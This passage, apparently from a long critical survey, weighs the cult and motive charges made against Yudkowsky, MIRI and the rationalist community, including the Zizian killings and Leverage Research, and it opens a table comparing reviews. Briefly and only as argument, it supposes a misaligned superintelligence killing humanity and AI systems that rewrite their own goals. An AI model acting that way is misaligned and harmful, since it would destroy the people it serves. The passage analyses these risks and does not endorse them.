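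Ian Duncan, a software engineer, published a much longer version of the charge in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan argued that the public could not judge this warning without knowing about the "twenty-five-year-old internet subculture" that the loudest warnings come from. He described "a social scene" of friendships, funding and love affairs that runs through the institutions now asking for public trust, but he did not allege a conspiracy. Two days later, the Chinese technology site Huxiu published a partial translation of the essay, *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), with a summary of its main points.

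Other critics are blunter. The New Statesman used the phrase "often racist cult," and Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, called everyone else in the field a smokescreen for a core group around Yudkowsky. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, quoted in Gyges's newsletter, wrote that Yudkowsky, Soares and people like them were "so deep in their sex cult" that they had made themselves hard to take seriously. But Roon added that Yudkowsky was "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century" and that he takes Yudkowsky's statements quite seriously. So even someone who makes the charge may not think it settles any question about AI.

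The "sex" in the phrase presumably refers to polyamory, which is common in the community. Adults who agree to have several partners are not controlling one another. Huxiu's summary of Duncan makes the more serious point that romantic ties overlap so heavily with power that a person may be unable to say no without losing a network of friends and colleagues.

### The Zizians

The most serious facts concern the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists around Jack LaSota, who blogged under the name Ziz. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists six deaths linked to the group, including those of two members. One member died during an attack on Curtis Lind, a California landlord, and Lind was later killed. Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, died of gunshot wounds at their home in Pennsylvania on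 31 December 2022. The border agent David Maland and a second member of the group died in a shootout on a Vermont highway in January 2025.

Teresa Youngblut, who was driving the car that Maland stopped in Vermont, has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (Elder-Connors, 2026) describes a defense motion about the grounds for the stop, in which her lawyers wrote that agents were trying to detain her and her companion, Felix Bauckholt, for "alien smuggling," although they knew that Bauckholt, a German, had a valid visa. The two sides were still exchanging evidence when Judge Christina Reiss held a hearing on 28 September 2026, the first in more than a year. Reiss set another for 23 November, according to Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*.

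Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko in June 2026 with murdering her parents. They believe she did not act alone. Barmann (2026), in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*, reported from the district attorney's press conference that there was still no "smoking gun." Zajko denies any part in the deaths and has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.

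Authorities describe LaSota as the group's leader. She, Zajko and a third person face state charges in Maryland of trespassing and illegal gun and drug possession. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, November 2026) reported that she would defend herself in the federal case. Her lawyers had earlier said that she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

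*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in Asterisk magazine in August 2025, is the fullest attempt to explain the violence. Its author, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, interviewed ten people connected with the community's troubled groups. Brennan concluded that the Zizians acted on an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, in which one should always escalate when threatened. Brennan admits that any account of the Zizians is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview.

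The case of Maximilian Snyder seems to support this explanation. Prosecutors allege that he killed Lind, the main witness in a case against several Zizians. The British writer Ian Leslie notes that Snyder never met LaSota but had read her blog. If the allegation is true, the ideas may have been enough to lead him to kill, since no leader was depriving him of sleep or giving him orders.

Decision theory is also the closest link between the Zizians and MIRI, which researched it for years. Yudkowsky and Soares have written about it, including about when to give in to threats, but the rule of always escalating is the Zizians' own and is not part of any of the five steps. LaSota also attended events run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organization close to MIRI, but later turned against CFAR. In November 2019 police arrested her and three others after they blocked the way to a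 CFAR gathering north of San Francisco. The known ties are shared reading and CFAR's events, and relations were hostile years before the first death.

### Leverage Research and CFAR

Leverage Research was an independent organization in the Bay Area that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. According to Brennan, its members diagrammed how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. They also practiced "belief reporting," in which they resolved to tell the truth and then said whatever they "really" believed. A member who was briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship because of it. Sessions to repair people's minds could last six hours or more.

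Some Leverage researchers came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons," at first as a metaphor. Over time, many came to believe the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious, and even deciding whose turn it was to get groceries meant working around other people's beliefs about magic. The organization eventually split into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

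Former members told Brennan that there was no single villain. A trainer who broke somebody down in a marathon session might be unable to sleep because of panic attacks from sessions she had been through herself. At Leverage, a research group that was setting up a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, while the groups whose members mostly discussed each other's minds got worse.

Leverage had its own leadership, and Brennan doesn't mention any MIRI staff or money being involved. It was unpopular with other rationalists, so its members had to defend it at parties and went to fewer, which isolated them further.

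CFAR grew out of MIRI in 2012, and the two shared offices in Berkeley for years. It runs workshops on thinking more rationally. Duncan refers to workshops that former participants describe as coercive, and according to Huxiu's summary, critics accuse CFAR of mind control. In Brennan's milder account, CFAR mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped those that didn't seem to leave people happier and better off. Brennan grants that CFAR sometimes blurred the lines between designing lessons, managing staff and giving therapy.

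Brennan had unusual access, but also close personal ties to some interviewees, who included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. A reader might therefore suspect Brennan of going easy on CFAR. Brennan's harsh treatment of Leverage is some evidence of independence, but not very strong evidence, because a community member risks less by criticizing an organization that was already unpopular.

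The most direct testimony about MIRI itself comes from Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who also knew Zizians and people from Leverage. In October 2021, after a former Leverage member had published her story, Taylor described secrecy and psychological strain in a post about her own time at and around MIRI and CFAR. MIRI did begin to keep most of its new research secret by default in 2018, because it feared that publishing could help others build dangerous AI. Many companies are at least as secretive, but secrecy was one of the things that went wrong at Leverage, where the healthier groups could not see what the others were doing and so could not object.

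### The winter solstice

Duncan's most memorable scene is the rationalists' Secular Solstice, held in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. Nearly five hundred people attended, including employees of organizations that build or try to contain AI. There were readings, a band and a choir of twenty-eight, and the chandeliers went dark one by one. At the darkest point the organizer, Raymond Arnold, told the room, "Guys… I don't think we're gonna make it."

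Arnold designed the holiday in 2011 and tried it out on nineteen friends in a New York apartment. He now helps run LessWrong and Lighthaven, the conference campus where the community meets, and has compared his role to that of a "village priest." Duncan is right that the evening offers what religions offer. A Remembrance Day service does too, with its music, readings and silence, but those rituals are not evidence that the war didn't happen.

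MIRI is connected to the solstice mainly through songs that express its ideas and friends of the organization who attend. Yudkowsky publicly praised the first solstice celebration. LessWrong, which he founded, now belongs to a separate organization, Lightcone Infrastructure.

The ceremony is weak evidence of control, because people buy a ticket, sing and go home. It is better evidence that people's friendships have become tied to their shared beliefs. Someone who decided over the summer that AI was probably safe could still attend in December, but much of the evening would be about a danger they no longer feared. That prospect would give believers a reason not to look too hard for objections, even though nobody was forcing them to keep the belief.

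### Six warning signs

Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, guesses that people associate five to ten traits with cults. A group with three or four of them starts to seem "cult-y," and people don't always distinguish it from a group that has them all. The rationalists have at least one of these traits, since they hold strong beliefs that most of society does not share.

*how to prevent ea from ever turning into a cult*, published anonymously, found that scholars have not settled on a checklist for identifying cults. One of the better-known lists, by Eileen Barker, a British sociologist who spent decades studying new religious movements, has six characteristics to watch for. The table applies them to the rationalist community as a whole, including MIRI, and to the worst parts of Leverage.

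| Barker's warning sign | Rationalist community, including MIRI | Leverage's most inward-looking groups |
|---|---|---|
| The group separates itself from society, geographically or socially | Partly. Many members live near one another and share houses, but ordinary careers such as programming are common | Yes. Researchers lived together, dated one another and got work, meals and therapy from Leverage |
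| Members depend on it more and more for their view of reality | Partly. Taylor says rationalists "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities" | Yes. Beliefs about demons spread through many groups |
| Other people make members' important decisions | Little sign of it. Brennan says Yudkowsky rarely directs his fans to do anything | Partly. A belief-reporting session could end a relationship |
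| It draws a sharp line between "us" and "them" and allows no discussion of it | Partly. Many distrust mainstream ways of reasoning, but they argue with critics in public | Largely. Groups kept secrets from each other and suspected sabotage |
| Leaders claim divine authority | No, though the young Yudkowsky claimed extraordinary intelligence | No. Some came to believe in the occult, but former members blame no single leader |
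| Leaders and the movement focus on one goal above all | Yes for MIRI, less so for the community | Mixed. Projects ranged from psychology to a cryptocurrency |

MIRI clearly shows only the last sign, which also fits most charities and every election campaign. On this evidence, the wider community is clannish but not a cult in the ordinary sense. Parts of Leverage came much closer, although they lacked a dominating leader. The Zizians may have come closer still. Several people told Brennan that the main indication that someone had joined them was that the person vanished from the internet for months.

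### Dissent and leaving

A controlling group usually punishes disagreement, but Yudkowsky's critics in and near the community have fared reasonably well. Paul Christiano publicly bet against him, and Ben Garfinkel listed his failed predictions on the EA movement's main forum. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave an outsider's view of the rationalists in his 2019 review of Tom Chivers's book about them, *The AI Does Not Hate You*. Aaronson had known Yudkowsky since about 2006 but kept his distance, partly because the community's "cultier aspects" repelled him. He found that rationalists enjoyed it when a visitor challenged them. He also praised Chivers for assessing their ideas on a scale from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive as other outsiders did.

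Aaronson gave four reasons for having since moved closer. Two were the rapid progress of machine learning and some research papers on AI risk that interested him. He also liked Scott Alexander's blog, and rationalists had stood by him when other people attacked him online over a comment about feminism. He acknowledged that their support taught him nothing about whether anyone would build a dangerous AI, but said that kind of thing "can tell you who your friends are." A reader commented that good blog posts and loyal friends are fine reasons to join a social club, but that an intellectual movement should offer something more.

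The reader had a point, since many people probably join movements this way. But Aaronson's new friends did not decide his views. He ended the review still unsure whether misaligned AI would threaten civilization even within the next five hundred years.

Aaronson, a professor with a career elsewhere, could come and go as he liked, but others had less freedom. Brennan found that most members of the dysfunctional groups were in a precarious position: mentally ill, unemployed, cut off by their families (often because they were transgender), or barely able to pay rent in the Bay Area. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from such groups, told Brennan that members of the same group could have very different experiences, depending largely on whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. Nobody will stop a person from leaving the rationalist community, but leaving can still be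 hard for someone whose job, home and partner are all inside it.

### What rationalists have written about cults

Yudkowsky tried to answer the charge in December 2007, before most newspapers had heard of him. *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* begins with a report that Wikipedia's administrators had become obsessed with banning their critics. He argued that any group with an unusual goal, good or bad, drifts toward cultishness unless it constantly resists, as a house warms up in summer when the air conditioner is switched off, so there was no need to look for a hidden flaw in the idea of an encyclopedia. Calling the goal "rationality" gives no protection, he argued, citing the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand, which had made reason its slogan. He thought people should ask how much cultishness a group has and where, rather than expect a simple yes or no.

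One of his readers remarked that this was just as true of "overcoming bias," the cause his blog was named for. Another wondered whether people who study bias become more honest or just better at rationalizing. A third questioned his analogy to physics, saying that disorder grows only if there are more disordered states than orderly ones, and that he hadn't shown there are more ways for a group to be cultish than sane.

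In *Cultish Countercultishness*, later that month, Yudkowsky argued against checklists, because a critic can call a group a cult over one item that fits, and a defender can deny it over one that doesn't, without either learning how the group reasons. He proposed looking at each trait separately, since sleep deprivation or threats to beat dissenters would be reason enough to stay away, whatever one called the group. He also conceded that his own causes were at risk, since giving people advice about how to think is "an inherently dangerous business." He complained that he could not win, because a real evil guru would also have a good explanation of why his group was not a cult.

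He is right about that, so the essays show that he saw the danger early, but not that he avoided it. Their most important sentence for the book is "Cultishness is a characteristic of groups more than hypotheses." That claim suits his interests, but the logic is sound.

Most of Brennan's interviewees also disagreed with Yudkowsky about the role of strange beliefs in cults. Yudkowsky mocked the idea that such beliefs directly cause the harm cults do, and treated strangeness as only a risk factor. These interviewees insisted that beliefs were the core of the problem and that isolation merely made it worse. Several said Yudkowsky's early essays supply the raw material for a cult, because they seem to promise that an art of thinking can solve a person's problems and admit them to a small elite that shapes the future.

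Brennan found that fear of AI played a part too. People who think humanity is about to go extinct, but lack the skills to work on the problem, may attach themselves to any project that claims to help, or spend years in tense conversations trying to fix whatever holds them back. High stakes also make people feel like heroes. In Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, Harry believes in "heroic responsibility," which means he is at fault for anything bad he could have prevented. Hermione objects that this leaves little room for others to act, and Duncan thinks the story never resolves this objection.

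These are real harms of believing what MIRI believes, but a harmful belief can still be true. Some patients correctly diagnosed with a fatal illness also turn to quacks. And most of the people Brennan describes as worried about AI did nothing dramatic. Mike Blume arrived depressed and unemployed, lived in the first rationalist group house, learned to program there, and now gives money to AI safety and global health charities.

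It is also unclear whether rationalists produce more bad groups than other people. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen, some of them harmless, but nobody has a comparable count for, say, yoga studios or start-ups. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, "just more interestingly dysfunctional." Journalists naturally write more about murders with a philosophy behind them than about other murders.

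### The three questions

None of these facts bears on any of the five steps. The nearest exception is Brennan's advice to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that nothing else matters. MIRI's argument is fairly long and reaches roughly that kind of conclusion. The advice is a good reason to be less confident in the conclusion than MIRI is, but it doesn't show which step is weak.

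Duncan has a stronger case on the second question, about testimony. According to Huxiu's summary, the people who evaluate AI systems and the people whose systems they evaluate belong to one core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, and no rules require anyone to step aside over a conflict of interest. Huxiu also translates a passage in which Duncan describes how a community that exists to overcome irrationality can start to treat membership as proof that a person has overcome it, which gives members less reason to check one another.

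Suppose two evaluators each have an 80 percent chance of catching a dangerous flaw in an AI system. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they learned the same methods from the same friends and overlook the same things, both will miss it 20 percent of the time, so hiring the second evaluator doesn't improve the chance of catching it.

The example also shows that the overlap can lead evaluators to understate danger as well as exaggerate it. Evaluators with friends at a laboratory may overstate a risk because they share those friends' fears, or let a risky system pass because they like them. The second mistake would make AI more dangerous than the public believes. MIRI is less exposed to that temptation than most, since it wants the laboratories to stop.

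When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, confirmed within hours that people there do believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger had earlier worked at MIRI, so his agreement supports MIRI's case less than a stranger's would. It still adds some support, because he can study systems that outsiders never see. He also puts the chance of extinction within a decade above one in ten, which suggests that he has not simply copied MIRI's figure, which is more than nine in ten if governments do not act.

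According to Huxiu's summary, Duncan proposes compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication of results, and outside oversight. Replication would help most with testimony, because a result that strangers can reproduce no longer depends on who first reported it. Declarations would be harder to get right. Shareholdings are easy to list on a form, but friendships, shared houses and former relationships are not, and few people would want to publish them. Outside overseers would also take time to train, and in a small field many of the people who know enough to judge the work will know each other.

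Conduct matters most to the third question, about trust with power. Governments should not choose the inspectors for a halt, or whoever decides when it ends, from one group of friends, whether the friends work at MIRI or at the companies. They would also want people who follow rules even when the stakes seem high enough to justify breaking them. Brennan worries about people breaking rules for this reason, and suggests that rationalists should talk more about "ethical injunctions," meaning things a person should not do even with a very good argument for doing them.

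## Explaining the belief by fear of death, money or ideology

Some critics focus more on why Yudkowsky and Soares believe superintelligence would kill people than on whether it would. They trace the warning to a fear of death, to the interests of the AI industry, or to an ideology whose followers hope to see the human species replaced. Any of these explanations could be true and the forecast still correct. C. S. Lewis used the word "Bulverism" for giving such an explanation instead of a refutation, but several of these critics also dispute the argument, and one agrees with most of it.

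### Fear of death

At the end of *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, his New Statesman review of the book, Gareth Watkins (2025) writes, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all," but says Yudkowsky "was never writing about that in the first place." Watkins thinks Yudkowsky was writing about death and arguing against it.

Watkins starts by treating the book as science fiction, which he thinks is more a criticism of the present than a prediction of the future. He then turns to *The Sense of an Ending*, in which the literary critic Frank Kermode argued that people always live in the middle of history and invent endings to give it a shape. An apocalypse lets them imagine that history has a beginning, a middle and an end, as a life does. Watkins adds that it also makes individual deaths seem to matter.

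The biographical evidence is the death of Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda in 2004, at age nineteen. Yudkowsky wrote a eulogy "free of comforting lies," in which he said no sentient being deserves death and nothing was left of his brother. He donated $1,800 to his own institute, following a Jewish custom of giving to charity after a death. Watkins finds the eulogy moving and sees its complaint, that people die and the world is therefore not good, throughout Yudkowsky's work.

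Watkins contrasts this with the views of Simone Weil, the French philosopher and mystic, who believed that God had withdrawn from the universe to leave room for it to exist, and that people approach God by giving up the self and accepting death. He compares her God with Yudkowsky's superintelligence, which he sees as "the biggest and most powerful superhero," a being that only wants to go on existing and get more of whatever it values. He thinks serious thought about death leads toward Weil's acceptance, which Yudkowsky refuses.

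Much of this is plausible as a reading of Yudkowsky, who has written against death for decades, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the warning. His institute turned to the alignment problem around 2003, before his brother died. Fear of death also fits his early wish for superintelligence as soon as possible at least as well as it fits his present wish for a halt, which could postpone any cure for aging beyond his lifetime. So the fear cannot explain why he changed sides. His opinion of what a superintelligence would do had changed, and the five steps are meant to justify his new opinion.

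Kermode's idea fits the book poorly too. In MIRI's forecast, a machine kills everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else, and nobody is left to find meaning in the story. Trying to prevent this may well give meaning to a campaigner's life, but other campaigns, such as those against malaria, do that too.

Watkins comes closest to addressing one of the five steps in a remark about IQ tests, where he doubts that "intelligence" exists as a discrete property. David Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, makes the complaint that Marche had passed on, that the book never properly defines the word. This could matter at step 4, where greater intelligence is supposed to decide the conflict, but that step requires only a machine that outperforms people, whether or not a single property underlies all its abilities.

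A reader might still give Yudkowsky's testimony slightly less weight, since someone unusually afraid of death may see deadly dangers that aren't there. The reduction should be small, because he did not raise this alarm while he thought superintelligence would be benign. Fear of death can also lead people to ignore a danger, so it could bias his critics too.

His attitude to death matters more to the question of how much to sacrifice for a halt. A person who regards death as the worst evil may accept a great deal of surveillance, or even a war, to prevent it. Others may weigh those harms differently. However, learning from Weil to accept one's own death does not give anyone the right to accept it for everybody else.

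### Unpaid advertising

The science writer Adam Becker reviewed the book for The Atlantic on 19 September 2025, under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying." A useful idiot is someone who sincerely promotes a cause without noticing whose interests it serves. Becker calls Yudkowsky and Soares earnest and says that, unlike many of the loudest voices on AI, "they are not grifters." He thinks they are simply wrong and fail to make an evidence-based scientific case.

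The complaint about evidence is a criticism of the argument itself, and its strength does not depend on the tone of the headline. Steps 2 to 4 rely heavily on comparisons with evolution, chess and old armies, which are not measurements. Yudkowsky and Soares can point to experiments on existing AIs, but nobody can safely test a superintelligence, which they consider part of the danger. Becker's objection seriously weakens the claim of a 99.5 percent chance of death, but it weakens the case for a halt less, because that case does not require nearly that much certainty.

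Becker's charge about whose interests the warning serves rests on a broader view in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. In Tech Policy Press' *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he agreed with an interviewer that whoever sets the terms of conversations about the future has power in the present, and that he wrote the book to contest the billionaires' terms. The book opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for immortality and abundance, as Farrell noted in his review. Religion News Service quotes Becker's conclusion that people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as people who predict salvation. Both groups tell the public that the companies are close to making something godlike. A reply on the technology blog dw2blog gives "three cheers" to Becker's complaint about the self-righteous certainty of these circles, but says that he refutes only weak versions of the worry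 about superintelligence.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna put more weight on money. Their book *The AI Con* went to press in late 2024, according to the design magazine Eye, so it was not a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In a passage that Religion News Service quotes, they grant that some signatories of public statements about AI risk are genuinely concerned. For others, they write, the danger is "a splashy way to hype their power." Their examples are Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who want investment in their AI companies, and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, who wants funding for a research center.

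This explanation fits Musk and Altman much better than it fits Bourgon. A company gains when investors think its product is powerful, and also if governments decide that only a responsible company should build it. MIRI has no such product and wants governments to outlaw everyone else's, so advertising is an unlikely motive. MIRI does depend on donors, and frightened donors may give more. But by 2024 it had made its own research a lower priority than campaigning to ban much of the field's research.

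Other details point the same way. Watkins and Émile Torres both hold it against MIRI that the investor Peter Thiel gave it money. Watkins also reports Thiel's opinion that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist," so if Thiel was buying influence, he has had a very poor return. In Truthdig, Torres reports that MIRI does not match its employees' retirement savings and takes this as a sign of how seriously it expects the end. (It also saves money.)

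The critics answer that a warning can work as an advertisement whether or not anyone means it to. In Religion News Service, Russell Johnson compares such warnings to anti-war films, which the director François Truffaut thought always end up glorifying war. Johnson also describes a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's assistant Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways. Amazon evidently expected this to sell the assistant.

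The history of the AI companies supports the critics here. Altman has said Yudkowsky played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. In Transformer, Shakeel Hashim calls the early warnings "intoxicating" and immediately goes on to discuss the young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI. In those years, though, Yudkowsky was saying that superintelligence would be enormously powerful and that careful people should build it, whereas he now says nobody should. Some readers will no doubt still come away impressed by the power and eager to get there first. Becker and Johnson give examples of that reaction but don't estimate how common it is compared with the reaction Yudkowsky wants.

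A later case is harder to explain as advertising. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI and lamented that governments had agreed on neither a pause nor a treaty. Bender and Hanna (2026) went through the recording on their podcast, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. Bender thought one panelist, the AI researcher David Krueger, only sounded as if he were holding the companies accountable. Hanna's reason was that his talk of machines acting on their own drew attention away from the people who decide what to connect the machines to. That is a fair complaint about emphasis, but a treaty that closed data centers would hold the companies to account more severely than most of the rules their critics propose.

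Bender also recommended following the money. Their guest Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, said that effective altruists were putting large sums into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Maréchal added that the same people were quarreling with the technology industry's right wing, which makes them unlikely to be promoting the industry.

Besides joking, the three criticized the argument itself. Bender said that superintelligence is "never gonna happen." If she is right, the first four steps describe something that won't occur, and there is no danger for a halt to prevent. Hanna supported her by criticizing the tests that companies use to show progress. The best score on one programming test, SWE-bench, rose from 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent, but Hanna said such scores reveal little about real work, and Bender pointed out that the answers may have been in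 the training data. These doubts about the test are reasonable, but Hanna was wrong to dismiss Krueger's statement that the leading companies use AI to write almost all their code. AI does now write most of it. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is coming, but a benchmark's weaknesses aren't enough to show that it never will.

Hanna also questioned whether greater intelligence leads to domination, and Bender noted that viruses and bacteria can kill people too. Both were objecting to step 4. Bender's example shows that a thing need not be intelligent to be deadly, but this is compatible with MIRI's claim that something far more intelligent than people could defeat them.

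Bender objected to step 5 because governments make promises about their own actions in nuclear treaties, while in an AI treaty they would make promises about private companies. The difference is real, but governments have made promises about private companies before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants.

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI systems do now, a complaint that would hold even if every speaker were sincere. A reviewer of *The AI Con* for the Indian news site Scroll.in likewise describes doomers and boosters as two sides of one coin, whose shared faith in technology leaves the companies in control. Attention is limited, so talk of superintelligence must sometimes draw it away from present harms. But the European Union's AI Act, one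 of Noema's examples, regulates present harms and also has a section on larger future risks. By Bender's count, only one of the Senate's nine forums on AI was entirely about extinction.

The two sides may partly agree on policy. Eye quotes Bender and Hanna's objection to "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that consume more and more energy. The halt MIRI proposes would stop that growth, so someone could reject the first four steps and still welcome much of what the fifth would do.

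### Torres on the meaning of "extinction"

Torres, a philosopher who once shared many of these hopes, attributes the warning to an ideology called TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements aim to use technology to transform human beings, bring on the singularity, or spread minds through space. Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to the far future, which could contain vastly more lives than the present. The page *TESCREAL* from DAIR, the research institute where Hanna works, credits Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru with coining the term in 2023.

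In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build human-level AI to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's prejudices survive among the people building such AI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

The label covers people with opposing plans for AI. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, applies it to Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, builds the kind of system that MIRI wants to ban. Amodei and Yudkowsky may well hope for similar things in the distant future, but that doesn't help a reader decide which of them is right about what to do now.

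The same newsletter shows that an explanation by motives can easily be applied to the person who offers it. Torres announces plans for an institute to oppose TESCREAL, hopes to influence newly elected members of Congress, and invites donors to get in touch. Torres also worked as a research assistant on one of Ray Kurzweil's books about the singularity before rejecting its message. A hostile reader could put Torres's criticism down to ambition and a reaction against a former belief, but that would have no more bearing on Torres's arguments than Bourgon's fund-raising has on MIRI's.

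In the Truthdig essay, Torres says Yudkowsky and Soares use "extinction" in a special sense. *Terminal extinction* means that *Homo sapiens* dies out. *Final extinction* means that it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants, such as enhanced people or minds running on computers. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares object only to final extinction, because they would count the descendants as "humanity."

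The evidence comes mostly from Yudkowsky's conversations. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not worried about being replaced by a better organism: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." He told another interviewer, Daniel Faggella, that if "sacrificing all of humanity" were the only reliable way to get godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun, he would ultimately do it, though he added that people do not face this choice. These statements are hard to reconcile with Watkins's claim that Yudkowsky's overwhelming fear is that he will one day not exist. People do have mixed motives, but two critics have each explained Yudkowsky by a single hidden motive, and their explanations conflict.

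Yudkowsky has also wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once people could have enhanced ones, and compared it to deliberately having a "crippled child." This passage best supports the word "eugenics," because in it he judges what kinds of people should be born. Torres also quotes a more ambiguous passage, in which Yudkowsky imagined that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and keep it as a park. Torres reads this as a callous plan for disposing of the species. But Yudkowsky had just described a happy future of luminous beings living in computers, and said there might be "enough real sentiment in people" to make the park happen, so he may have meant that people who had moved elsewhere would preserve their old planet out of affection.

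Suppose that Torres is right about the special meaning. The table shows where it would make a difference.

| Outcome | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | Torres | Yudkowsky and Soares, as Torres reads them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Opposed | Opposed |
| Posthuman descendants replace *Homo sapiens* | Yes | No | Opposed | In favor, if the descendants are better |
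| The species lives on and never builds superintelligence | No | No | In favor | A tragedy |

The book's forecast is the outcome in the first row, where the two meanings agree. If everyone dies and leaves nothing behind but a machine indifferent to people, the species is extinct in either sense, so the first four steps don't depend on the definition. Torres accepts the conclusion of those steps but doesn't think anyone is close to building a superintelligence. Because Torres is so hostile to MIRI, this agreement is stronger testimony than a rationalist's would be.

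Torres disagrees about whether anyone could ever control a superintelligence, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. An AI that keeps rewriting itself would need a guarantee that every new version was as safe as the last. If each rewrite had a 99.9 percent chance of preserving the AI's good intentions, the chance that they survived a thousand rewrites would be 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. But the analogy doesn't prove that control is impossible, because the laws of physics forbid perpetual motion, while no known law forbids a machine from keeping its goals. An AI that began with good intentions would also have a reason to check each rewrite, and might get better at it, so the risk per rewrite could fall.

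If Yampolskiy is right, the halt should never end, and Torres wants a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Soares want only a temporary one. Torres says they want it to end "as quickly as possible," which is unfair, because they suggest that another eighty years might be enough. Konstantinou suggested in Arc that their book plays down their transhumanism because they are trying to build a coalition.

Torres's criticism matters to a reader deciding what to support. Everyone in this coalition can agree to stop now, but their aims differ. They would disagree later, because Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to take over the work on alignment. Someone who joined the campaign to keep humanity roughly as it is might be dismayed to find that the halt was being used to prepare to change it. Such a person could still back an immediate stop, but should ask for a treaty that treats enhancing people as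 a separate decision and does not let those who look forward to what follows the halt decide when it ends.

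## Which reviewers addressed the argument

Many reviewers paid little attention to Yudkowsky's motives and tried to say where the book's reasoning fails. In the twenty reviews compared below, twelve reviewers dispute at least one of the five steps, and only five use religious or cult language as more than decoration. The "Scientology manual" line, which may be the one people remember, is not typical of the coverage.

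Several reviewers liked the book. In the Guardian, David Shariatmadari called it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow." Tom Whipple of The Times, quoted on Penguin Australia's page for the book, wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares "make a credible case for not being mad," though he hoped they were mad, because he could see no way out. Publishers put only their best reviews on such pages, but the trade journals for booksellers and librarians were favorable too. Booklist gave it a starred review and called it a "fire alarm." Publishers Weekly called it an "urgent clarion call" but noted that it presents very few opposing views, and Kirkus found its warnings persuasive but doubted that world leaders would cooperate. Kevin Canfield recommended it in the San Francisco Chronicle.

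The most detailed criticism came from people who already followed AI closely. Gary Marcus reviewed the book for the Times Literary Supplement and Jacob Aron for New Scientist. Collier, a rationalist who worries about superintelligence herself, reviewed it for Asterisk in *More Was Possible*. Kraus (2025) reviewed it for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Ian Leslie, in the Observer, was not convinced that superintelligence is imminent or would probably wipe out humanity. Sigal Samuel's essay for Vox was headlined *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*.

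### Twenty reviews compared

The table lists one 2025 review from each of twenty publications. It is a convenience sample of reviews discussed in earlier sections, the most detailed critical reviews, and the best-known favorable ones. It leaves out blogs, forum posts and profiles. It also leaves out Torres's Truthdig essay, which is as much about ideology as about the book and would add one more hostile use of religious language. A second Spectator review, in which Paul Wood called the book important, is also left out and would add one more favorable verdict.

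"Ornament," "cue" and "premise" have the same meanings as in the section on religious language. "Doom" does not count as religious wording, because the book's title invites it, but "apocalypse" does. One writer made these judgments, often from quoted passages, so "none" means only that the writer found no religious wording.

| Publication and reviewer | Date (2025) | Religious or cult language | Steps disputed | Verdict |
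|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booklist | 2 Sept. | None | None | Favorable |
| San Francisco Chronicle, Canfield | 2 Sept. | None | None | Favorable |
| The Times, Whipple | 13 Sept. | Ornament | None | Favorable |
| Guardian, Shariatmadari | 22 Sept. | None | None | Favorable |
| Publishers Weekly | Undated | None | None | Favorable |
| Kirkus | Undated | Ornament | 5 | Favorable |
| Wired, Levy | 5 Sept. | Cue | 4, 5 | Mixed |
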